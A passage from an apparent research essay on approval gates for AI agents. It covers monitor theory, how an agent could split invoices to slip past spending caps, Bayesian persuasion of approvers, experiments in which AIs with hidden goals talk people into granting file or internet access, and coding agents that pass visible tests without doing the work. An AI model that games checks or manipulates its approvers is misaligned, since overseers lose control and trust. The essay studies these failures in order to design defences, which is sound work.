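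Secrecy falls outside the class for another reason. Suppose an agent has read a confidential bid and then chooses which of two permitted payments to make first. Whether its choice reveals anything depends on whether it would have chosen differently after reading a different bid. A monitor that sees only one run can't determine this. For the same reason, it can't detect the violations Pandey and colleagues describe that appear only when one compares two runs.

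The condition on partial runs also excludes some policies that allow mistakes to be corrected later. A company might accept an accidental overpayment if the supplier refunds it the next day, but a monitor must block the overpayment because the run might end before the refund.

Designers can often enforce a stricter policy instead. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it reads a file. This rule stops the program from leaking the file in a message, but also blocks harmless messages. In the extreme case, a gate prevents all violations by refusing everything. Even the no-sending rule depends on a complete definition of "send", and Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send messages, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

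The theorem applies to monitors that can only watch a program and stop it. A gate that can also act, for example by holding the customer's money and returning it if nothing arrives, can enforce some policies that these monitors can't. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later worked out which policies rewriting a program can enforce, and corrected problems in the earlier account of monitors.

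The rule "Nobody spends more than $500 on one purchase without review" is a safety property, so Schneider's limit does not explain the split invoices. A monitor could stop the second invoice if it had a reliable record of which invoices belonged together. The company lacks that record, so the gate can't verify whether two invoices are for the same purchase, which is the problem of unverifiable facts from contract theory.

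### Repairing the payment rule three times

Without such a record, the company can try to forbid split purchases by their outward signs, but it is likely to run into the problem Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". When designers forbid the plan that an AI prefers, it tends to choose the most similar plan that the prohibition does not cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness and which plans to give people heroin. Its programmers forbid heroin but do not change the goal that made it attractive, so the AI turns to cocaine. When they forbid every known drug, it considers inventing a new one.

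To stop the agent from buying something for $2,000 without review, the company first adds a daily cap. The gate pays no more than $1,000 a day and sends anything beyond that to a person. The agent gets around the cap by submitting two invoices on Monday and two on Tuesday. If three departments order unrelated goods for $400 each on the same day, the cap also delays the third payment.

Next, the company adds a cap of $500 per supplier in any 30 days. A single supplier can no longer bill for the whole purchase, but four suppliers with the same owner can bill $500 each. The cap also stops honest payments to a cleaning firm that charges $150 a week, because its fourth invoice brings the total to $600.

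The company then treats suppliers that share an owner, an address or a bank account as one. The agent can still split the purchase among four independent suppliers, each providing one part of the equipment. An electrician and a caterer who rent offices in the same building now share one $500 allowance, so if each charges $300, the gate holds up the second bill.

The repairs make evasion harder. The agent now needs two days and four independent suppliers instead of a few minutes and one supplier. Adding a condition for approval also can't let through anything that the gate previously refused. But each repair holds up more legitimate payments, and the remaining evasions look more and more like normal business. A company may have good reasons to buy parts from four independent firms. If the rule instead depended on what each payment was for, the gate would have to rely on a description that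 the agent supplies.

Arbital's article predicts this pattern when three conditions hold: the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, it has so many options that designers can't be sure they have described all the close substitutes, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. A purchasing agent that reports a refusal and stops does not meet the first condition. The article supports its prediction with thought experiments and with the way people respond to new laws. Some tax systems have general laws against avoidance because people respond this way. This evidence makes the pattern plausible for AI but doesn't show how common it is.

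The AI researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed in the comments but drew a different conclusion. He thought a system built to maximise something while avoiding a list of bad solutions "looks totally doomed", and he expected sensible developers to build something else. If they succeed, the purchasing agent will understand why the company reviews large purchases and won't try to split them. A company that could rely on this would have much less need for a gate.

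### Gaps that the requester cannot reach

A gap does harm only if the requester can reach it. Let *R* be the set of combinations of situation and action that the requester can bring about. In the notation used earlier, it can exploit only

{ (*σ*, *a*) ∈ *R* : π_spec(*σ*, *a*) = permit and π_req(*σ*, *a*) = deny }.

Designers can shrink this set without improving their definition of a purchase, by reducing what the requester can do.

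Designers can check every option in a very small domain. In Arbital's example of tic-tac-toe, if they forbid an AI to play in the center, they can go through the other eight squares and confirm that none serves almost the same purpose. A gate that lets an agent choose between two thermostat settings is similarly easy to check, but one that lets it write and run programs is not.

For larger domains, Arbital recommends listing approved strategies instead of forbidding bad ones, which is the idea behind default deny. The payment gate does this with suppliers. If the list contains only three unlinked suppliers, each capped at $500 a month, the agent can't spend $2,000 in a month however it divides the purchase. But a short list of actions can still allow an enormous number of choices. If the list includes "send an email", for example, the agent can write anything in the email.

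Limits on amount, rate and time restrict the requester in another way, because they hold whichever plan it chooses. After the three repairs, the most that the gate can pay in any 30 days without involving a person is

min(30 × $1,000, *n* × $500),

where *n* is the number of unlinked suppliers on the list. With ten suppliers, this comes to $5,000. The original rule had no ceiling at all, since it allowed any number of invoices. So although the repairs never captured what the company meant by a purchase, they did limit its possible loss, and the company can calculate that limit without predicting any of the agent's tricks.

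A limit works best when harm grows with the quantity the gate measures. A spending cap barely restricts what the agent buys, and one short command can delete a database. As with any gate, the limit must also cover every route to the same effect.

### Proofs of safety

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose a much more ambitious use of automated gates. They expect advanced AI to manipulate people through "persuasion, bribery or blackmail", so they think it is risky to let small groups of people control dangerous equipment. Computer chips would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it met a specification. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and other sensitive devices would check that an action complied with formal rules before carrying it out.

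Proofs are often hard to find but easy to check, and the proposal relies on this. An untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, and people need to trust only the specification, the checker and the hardware. One existing proof checker has about 300 lines of code and, like a signature check, cannot be persuaded.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is sound for a finite system that the axioms describe completely. For a real device, the lack of a proof may only mean that the description is incomplete. There may also be a proof that nobody has found.

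The more practical difficulty is again writing the specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to leave to people, with help from AI. They accept that nobody yet knows how to specify "Don't harm humans" formally, but reply that proofs of simpler properties would already be valuable, such as a proof that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That would rule out many attacks. But a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the computer can meet the specification and still let the thief in.

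Proofs share this weakness with existing enforcement tools for AI agents, which "faithfully enforce the flawed specification", as Choi and colleagues put it. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. AI has since become much better at both, so deciding what to prove now looks like the greater obstacle.

Proofs about physical devices also depend on a description of the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe advanced AI was feasible and noted that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. A missing detail about the device or its surroundings seems a more immediate danger than new physics. Similarly, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that when an AI system plans with an imperfect model of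 its environment, the model will almost inevitably rank some pair of strategies in the wrong order if the set of strategies is large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of this problem can't arise, which gives some theoretical support for time limits.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest several applications that rely on simple limits like these. A program could have an expiry date. A chip could work only in certain places, or could need a steady supply of digital tokens to run, so that a regulator could slow it down or shut it off. These limits don't require a formal definition of harm, but they do require a correct clock, a reliable location sensor and tamper-proof hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors and tamper detection among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

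## Theoretical effects of hearing the requester's arguments

According to economic theory, even an approver who reasons perfectly may gain nothing from hearing the requester's case if the requester chooses the evidence. This is a reason for caution about having an approver decide each request on its merits, which a company might prefer because written rules tend to leave gaps.

### How chosen evidence persuades a perfect reasoner

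*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The example's numbers also fit an approval gate. Suppose an AI agent submits 1,000 requests, 300 safe and 700 unsafe, and neither the agent nor the approver knows which are which. The approver accepts any request that is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the agent wants as many approvals as possible.

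Without evidence, each request is 30% likely to be safe, so the approver refuses them all. If the agent ran a perfect test on every request and reported the results, the approver would approve the 300 safe ones. But the agent does better with a weaker test, one that passes every safe request and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. This test passes 600 requests, 300 of them safe and 300 unsafe. The approver knows exactly how it works and calculates

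P(safe | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The approver approves 60% of all requests, and half of those are unsafe. No test could get the agent more approvals, because at least half of the approved requests must be safe on average and only 300 requests are safe.

The approver makes 300 mistakes, all unsafe approvals. It would have made the same number by refusing everything, though those would have been wrongful refusals. With the evidence, the agent therefore gets twice as many approvals as it would under a perfect test, but the approver is right no more often than before.

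### What the requester must commit to

This result depends above all on the agent's commitment to a test. The agent chooses the test before it knows the result, the approver knows which test it chose, and the agent can't hide or alter what the test finds. Without this commitment, the approver could learn nothing from a "pass". *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) considers the same prosecutor when he can say anything he likes, and finds that the judge ignores him and always acquits, so in this model he is less persuasive than if he couldn't lie at all.

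Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where the assumption is roughly true, such as clinical trials, where researchers must register the design before they enroll anyone. A coding agent is in a similar position if it chooses the tests for its own code and the company's software records every result.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a requester may need much less commitment than this. In the paper, the requester runs tests in private and reveals only the results it likes, but can't fake any. If it can always run at least one test and wants approval in every case, it can do as well as before. For example, suppose the approver knows that the requester can test each request twice. The requester picks a stricter test, which passes every safe request but only 24.4% of unsafe ones, and shows the approver a pass if it gets one. An unsafe request produces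 at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.756² ≈ 43%, so the approver, who allows for the hidden attempts, again approves 60% of requests.

Forcing the agent to disclose every result would therefore not solve the problem. The company would do better to choose the tests itself.

The model also assumes that the approver knows the 30% figure and has no other information, and that the agent can design any test it wants. If 80% of requests were safe, the approver would approve everything by default and the agent would have no reason to produce evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can benefit the agent more, so 60% is a ceiling, but only if the approver reasons perfectly. Experiments suggest that AI can sway real people in ways the model leaves out.

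### When a fixed rule does better

Now suppose the company replaces the approver with a fixed rule that ignores the agent's evidence and passes 90% of safe requests and 5% of unsafe ones. These figures are only an illustration. The agent then looks for gaps in the rule, and the share of unsafe requests that pass goes up. For every 1,000 requests, the results are:

| Gate | Unsafe approvals | Wrongful refusals | Total mistakes |
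|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Perfect reasoner, best persuasion | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Rule, 5% of unsafe requests pass | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Rule, 20% pass | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Rule, 43% pass | 300 | 30 | 330 |

At first the rule is much better than persuasion. The two admit equally many unsafe requests when the agent gets a share *e* of such requests past the rule, where 0.70 × *e* = 0.30, so *e* is about 43%. If wrongful refusals also count, the rule loses its advantage at about 39%. Above 39%, it also makes more mistakes than refusing everything would.

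The better choice therefore depends on how far requesters can exploit the rule, which a company cannot learn from a theorem. The rate of exploitation could also jump, for example from almost zero to almost 100% of large purchases once an agent discovers that it can split invoices.

The 43% also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A 50% threshold makes sense if an unsafe approval and a wrongful refusal are equally bad. If one unsafe approval is as bad as nine wrongful refusals, the approver should require 90% confidence that a request is safe. The agent's best test can then pass only 1 in 21 unsafe requests, or about 33, slightly fewer than the 35 that get past the rule before anyone exploits it. Under this weighting, even the unexploited rule is worse than refusing everything, so a company guarding something very dangerous needs a much stricter rule.

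### Committing to a response in advance

An approver can also keep listening but decide beforehand how to respond. Suppose an approver who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad announces that they will approve only at 90% confidence. The agent now has to offer the stronger test to get any approvals, and the approver's mistakes fall from 300 to about 33. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes this kind of threat, in which the receiver ignores the sender unless the evidence serves the receiver well enough. The threat is hard to keep because if the agent offers a test that leaves the approver 80% sure, approving looks like the right decision. An agent that expects the approver to give in has no reason to offer a better test, but a gate that enforces the threshold can't give in.

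But the threat backfires if the agent has no better test. The approver then refuses everything and makes 300 mistakes, instead of the 75 it would have made by approving the requests that passed. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) looks for a rule that works tolerably well when the approver knows neither what the requester wants nor what evidence it can produce. It finds that deciding each case on its merits can lose the entire value of perfect evidence, much as in the example above. The best rule in the paper's model is a quota, which fixes the share of requests the approver will accept and lets the evidence determine only which ones.

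With a 30% approval quota, the agent can't gain approvals by designing weaker tests. If it cares at all about getting the right requests approved, it has a reason to produce the best evidence it can. The model assumes that it does care, and that its only other motive is a preference for certain decisions, but a hostile agent might not care. The misaligned AI in *Friend or Foe* (2025), a model of delegation to an AI whose alignment is unknown, lies about individual cases while sending each message as often as an aligned AI would. A quota would not stop that. Under the quota, the gate would also approve 30% of requests in a week when only 10% were safe.

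Approvers may also be tempted to relax once a requester has a good record. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) model an employer who tests a candidate on probation, where a bad candidate can fake good results with some effort. An employer who can commit keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain of the candidate's type.

### Fixing which facts are enough

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only part of what a speaker claims. Suppose an agent wants to install a program whose security and reliability each have a score between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. The approver wants to accept the program if the scores total at least 1, but has time to check only one of them. The agent knows both scores and wants approval whatever they are.

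An approver who ignores the agent can do no better than to check one score, say security, and approve if it is at least 1/2. This gives the wrong answer in 1/4 of cases. The approver does better by announcing that the agent may point to either score and will get approval if that score turns out to be at least 2/3. Mistakes then fall to 1/6 of cases. Wrongful refusals, where both scores are fairly good but neither reaches 2/3, make up 1/18 of all cases, and bad approvals, where one score is very good and the other very poor, make up 1/9.

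The bar has to rise because the agent will always point to its better score. If the approver let the agent choose the score but left the bar at 1/2, the error rate would return to 1/4. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes a similar result for requesters who can falsify test results at a cost, where the best test sets its pass mark above the level that qualifies.

Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule can bring the probability of a mistake below 1/6 here. Take a good program with scores (0.6, 0.6) and two bad ones with (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). Each bad program shares one score with the good one, so an agent can describe it as the good one and truthfully report that score. The approver checks only one score, so they must either refuse the good program or accept one of the bad ones. If the approver decides at random, the chances of a mistake on the three programs still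 add up to at least 1. Applying this argument to many such triples gives the limit of 1/6.

Random checks do reduce errors in some other problems. Suppose a request is good if it meets at least two of three conditions, and each condition is equally likely to hold or not. The best predictable rule is wrong in 25% of cases. If the agent must name two conditions that hold and the approver checks one of them at random, the error rate falls to 18.75%.

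A gate of this type doesn't quite meet the earlier definition of unpersuadable, because the agent's message determines what it checks. But approval still depends on the fact being checked, so eloquence doesn't help. The approver also doesn't always need a machine to enforce the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for two aspects with finitely many possible values, there is an optimal rule that a rational listener would want to follow after hearing the speaker, even without being bound to it. Arieli and Stewart list several later papers that also found conditions under which the listener gains nothing from commitment. In such cases, the argument for building the rule into software is that real approvers get tired or make mistakes.

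### Delegation within limits

A company can also use an agent's knowledge without hearing its arguments, by letting it choose within a limit. Bengt Holmström analysed this in 1977, and *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses his result in a simple model. Suppose the right budget for a task is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but always wants $100 more, and the company's loss grows with the square of the error.

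The best rule is a cap. A cap of *c* dollars binds whenever the right amount is above *c* − 100, and it should equal the average right amount in those cases:

*c* = ((*c* − 100) + 1,000) / 2, which gives *c* = 900.

In this example, the company does better by letting the agent choose any amount up to a cap than by listening to its advice and then deciding. With the cap, the typical error (the root mean square) is $93, compared with $100 if the agent could spend freely and $289 if the company ignored the agent and always allotted $500. If the agent could only give advice, the error would be at least $176, because the company would have to discount what the agent said.

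The greater the conflict, the lower the cap should be. An agent that wants $300 too much should get a cap of $700. If it wants at least $500 too much, the company should set the budget itself. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, similarly find that letting the agent choose from a single unbroken range is optimal when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Even then, *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out that a cap can rule out an action both sides would prefer. In the example, that happens when a task needs $1,000.

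A cap reveals nothing if the agent always wants the same thing, because the agent will always spend up to it. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show that random refusals can still get information out of such an agent. Suppose a task needs either read-only or full access, with equal probability. The agent always values full access at 2, read-only access at 1 and a refusal at 0. The company gains 1 from granting the right access and loses 3 from granting the wrong access. If the company grants all requests for read-only access and half of those for full access, the agent expects 1 either way and has no reason to lie. If the agent asks for what the task needs, the company gains 0.75 on average, compared with 0 if it refuses everything.

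However, this scheme fails if the agent values full access at 3, because the agent will then always ask for it and the company will lose 0.5 on average. It also fails if the agent can repeat a refused request until it is approved by chance.

### True arguments that go unheard

Ignoring true arguments does more harm when more of a company's requesters are honest. In the earlier illustration, an honest agent that ran a perfect test and reported every result would let the approver avoid all mistakes, while the fixed rule would still make 65. Suppose some agents do this, the rest use the persuasive test, and the approver can see which test each agent used. Listening then produces fewer mistakes than the fixed rule does when no one exploits it, as long as less than about 22% of requests (65/300) come from agents using the persuasive test. A company that deals mostly with honest requesters may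 therefore make more mistakes by ignoring arguments than by listening to them.

Glazer and Rubinstein's approach can recover some of this loss. For the urgent $520 repair that the payment gate blocked, the company could decide in advance that a maintenance ticket opened by a staff member justifies going over the limit. But if water is leaking into the server room and nobody has opened a ticket, the repair will still have to wait, even if the agent truthfully reports the leak.

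## Experiments on people whom an AI tries to persuade

The models in the previous section assume an approver who reasons perfectly, and experiments can show how far real people fall short. The experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues is the closest to an approval gate. In one of its tasks, a coding agent helps the participant set up a website and asks for permissions along the way. When the agent is hostile, it tries to get permission to read and change everything in the participant's home directory, which holds all of a user's personal files, even though the website needs only its own folder.

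### A request for file access

Each participant did four tasks by text chat. Besides setting up the website, they hired one of two candidates, chose a business strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three funds. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the tasks, picked at random, and helped honestly in the other two. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but couldn't block anything.

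With a warden, the share of decisions that matched the hostile AI's goal fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. It fell by 39 percentage points in the file-access task, 45 in the investment task, 38 in the board presentation task and 19 in the hiring task, where the drop could be due to chance.

The warden also lowered the success rate of honest AIs, by 8.6 points on average. In the file-access task, it sometimes objected when an honest agent asked to read the website's own folder, and participants became less willing to agree. They usually offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files, and seldom refused outright. An approval gate that made this kind of mistake would do fairly little harm.

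The file-access result is imprecise because, with 120 participants and two hostile conversations each, it comes from only about 60 conversations. The 65.4% also includes any decisions that participants would have made without a push, and some people would probably have hired the weaker candidate anyway. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a warden, because both groups would make such mistakes.

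Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 14 tasks with AI models in place of the human participants. In one, an AI confined to a test environment asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. Hostile AIs succeeded in 34.7% of the simulated conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. Even wardens no more capable than the model they protected cut the rate to 13.5%. But the simulated participants behaved differently enough from real ones that these rates are weak evidence of how easily people are persuaded.

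### Speed and volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

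| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any stage of their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

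The AI stopped being more persuasive than the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, it also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

Groups of persuaders, both human and AI, that made more factual claims changed opinions more. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups in how much opinions changed, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

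The researchers limited speed and length together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that length matters by itself. In one of its experiments, AI and human advisers left about the same time between messages, but the AI's messages were roughly four times as long. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't know the answers, so length is probably only part of the explanation.

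A company could therefore make its approvers safer by limiting how much a requester may write. But if the results of Hackenburg and colleagues carry over, the approver would still face a requester about as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

Opinions on policy differ greatly from approvals, since nothing happens when someone's rating changes and often no answer is clearly right. The fourth experiment tested an action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

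The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. This does little to protect an approval gate, because an approved action usually takes effect long before then. The researchers didn't measure opinions after a day or two, so the study can't show whether a 48-hour time lock would give a persuaded signer enough time to reconsider.

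### Choosing a plainly worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a decision with a right answer. Participants first chose how many of 100 tokens to invest in each of six rounds, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 tokens per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 tokens and 3%. Leaving aside market gains and losses, an investor who puts in *x* tokens per round keeps

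(*x* − 2) × 0.91 with fund A, and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with fund B.

For someone investing 100 tokens, that is 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B, so B is better whatever the market does. For someone investing 45, A is better, with 39.1 against 37.8 for B. B becomes better above about 67 tokens.

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The share was 87.2% when a chatbot promoted that fund and 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers gave it no persuasion strategies. Participants most often sent it just one message.

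Participants who could choose well without help were also vulnerable to persuasion. Of those who invested at least 67 tokens, 87.7% picked the better fund on their own, but only 48.4% did so when the chatbot argued against it. The better fund for this group was the one with the lower percentage fee, so some may have picked it for that fee alone, without understanding the problem.

These figures also show how honest advice must be to be worth hearing. If the chatbot promotes the better fund in a share *h* of cases, the percentage of participants who choose correctly is

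87.2 × *h* + 34.4 × (1 − *h*).

This exceeds 63.7 only if *h* is above about 0.55, so these participants would have done better to ignore the chatbot unless more than about 55% of its advice was honest.

A fixed rule that applied the two formulas would have chosen correctly every time. But the researchers designed the task so that such formulas existed, and a company is more likely to leave a decision to a person when it has no formula.

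### Disclosures and warnings

Telling people about a conflict of interest made no detectable difference. In another version of the experiment, the researchers described the chatbot as belonging to a bank and told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. The researchers expected this to make investors more skeptical. But when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% chose the better one, almost the same as the 34.4% without the disclosure. Investors didn't learn how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it, so a fuller disclosure might work better.

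The warden's warnings may have worked because they were more specific than the bank's disclosure, which gave only a general reason for doubt. In the file-access task, for example, the warden gave a participant a reason to refuse that particular request: a website project didn't need access to the whole home directory. The simulations support this explanation. Hostile AIs' success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain the problem than when it could only send a standard notice of risk. Nobody has yet repeated that comparison with human participants.

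A warden that looks for manipulative tactics could miss a lot of effective persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, tested two versions of an AI that secretly promoted one option. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, though they may not have caused it.

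The warden's instructions list tactics like false urgency, guilt and false claims of authority. The warden would have much less to detect if an AI calmly presented dozens of facts, some of them wrong.

### Differences between domains

Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements in Britain, the United States and India. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI. The table shows the share of participants who changed sides, among those who at first leaned against the option that the cards or the AI promoted.

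| Subject | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI's advantage over the cards was by far the largest in finance. In health, the version told not to deceive did no better than the cards, and the version told to manipulate did only moderately better.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people resist AI more when their health is involved. The health cards looked like reviews by other users and were more persuasive than the cards on the other subjects, so the AI was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI's built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made it less engaging.

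People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the finance task, 52% of those who read the cards staked bonus money on their chosen investments, compared with 62% of those who talked to the AI told to manipulate. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

A company therefore can't apply a success rate from one of these experiments to requests for money or computer access. Only the file-access task closely resembles such a request, and it is among the smallest of the experiments.

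### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

An approver who deals with the same requester many times might learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned to argue for a particular answer.

The version that was hardest for the AI had 420 students. In the fifth discussion, the AI argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt about 95% sure of. The researchers varied whether the AI had been right or wrong in the first four discussions, and whether participants saw the correct answer after each one. The table shows how many participants the AI talked out of their correct answer.

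| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could be chance. People learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they were told the correct answers. In earlier experiments with questions participants felt unsure about, an adviser that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of those who had seen the correct answers and 89% of those who hadn't.

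Approvers often lack this kind of feedback, because the harm from a bad approval may appear months later or never come to light. Feedback also has a drawback, because an AI that gives good advice until it wants something important would benefit from the trust it had earned, judging by the 67%. This is a reason to keep checks just as strict for requesters with a good record.

In the same experiment, some participants heard no arguments and only read a line stating the adviser's answer. In the fifth discussion, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. This supports keeping a requester's arguments away from the approver.

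But the arguments also helped people recognise good advice. The next table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the first four discussions. It includes only those who initially disagreed with the adviser and never saw the correct answers.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

A conversation made people 16 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer but 56 points more likely to accept a right one. At these rates, hearing the arguments improves decisions if the adviser is right in more than about 22% of disagreements. That threshold is much lower than the 55% from the fund experiment, so this result is more favourable to listening. However, the comparison is exploratory because Jones and colleagues hadn't planned it in advance. The right and wrong advice also went to different groups of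 people.

The benefit also seems to depend on how much people already know. When participants were unsure of their answer, they followed false advice about as often as true advice. If the same holds for approvals, a company should be more willing to show the requester's reasons to an approver who knows the subject well than to one who doesn't.

### From online participants to trained approvers

None of these five studies tested people who approve requests for a living. Professionals took part only as persuaders or advisers, such as the canvassers and the 200 financial advisers in one part of the fund experiment. The people making the decisions were students and members of online panels, and they had little to lose. In the fund experiment, someone who invested all 100 tokens per round lost only about 2% of the final value by choosing the wrong fund.

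A trained approver has several advantages over these participants. The most important is probably access to records. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, while a clerk can phone the manager who supposedly agreed to a $2,000 invoice. But this helps only if the clerk makes the call and the request depends on a checkable fact. The investors knew both funds' fees, and most still followed bad advice.

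Expertise should help too. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded 84% of people when they were unsure of their answer, but 42% when they were confident and correct. An approver who gave in 42% of the time would still be a poor guard for anything dangerous.

Approvers can also take more time and ask a colleague. Jones and colleagues limited each conversation to five minutes, and participants in all five studies decided without human colleagues. The warden, the closest thing to a second opinion in these experiments, more than halved the hostile AI's success. A human colleague might help as much, but perhaps not after hearing only the requester's version.

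Other differences favour the requester. A company's AI agent may deal with the same approvers for months and learn which explanations they accept, while the AIs in these studies had one or a few short conversations with a stranger. Wachowiak and colleagues gave their hostile AI the personality scores of some participants, with no clear benefit, but a record of an approver's past decisions would probably be more useful. The warden and fund experiments also used small, fast models. Real approvers sometimes click "approve" without reading, a separate failure that these experiments weren't designed to measure.

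In all five studies, the researchers told the AI what to argue for. The results therefore show what can happen when an AI tries to persuade someone, but not how often a company's own agents would try.

Trained approvers would probably do much better than these participants on requests they can check against records. The experiments give much less reason to expect such an advantage when a decision depends mainly on the requester's own explanation.

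## Tests of AI agents against fixed automatic checks

An approval gate that doesn't consider a requester's arguments is protected from persuasion, but the requester can still look for gaps in its rule. Most of the evidence on how often AI agents do this comes from programming, where researchers have given agents thousands of tasks with automatic checks.

Programmers check code with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected answers. A test suite is a fixed rule because it returns "pass" or "fail" regardless of what an AI agent writes about its work. Many software teams use one as an approval gate and add new code to a product only if the tests pass. But an agent can sometimes pass without doing the job, for example by storing the expected answers instead of writing a program that computes them.

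Researchers can also check afterwards whether the agent did the job, by running further tests that it never saw or reading the record of every command it gave. A company that has paid four $500 invoices rarely has such good evidence.

### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written description and visible tests it could use to improve its program. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while hidden tests combine features that the description already requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group the results, and a hidden test would do both in a single query.

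The researchers measured the gap

Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_hidden,

where each *s* is the share of tests that the program passes. They also had a reference program for every task that passes both sets, so a gap of zero is always possible.

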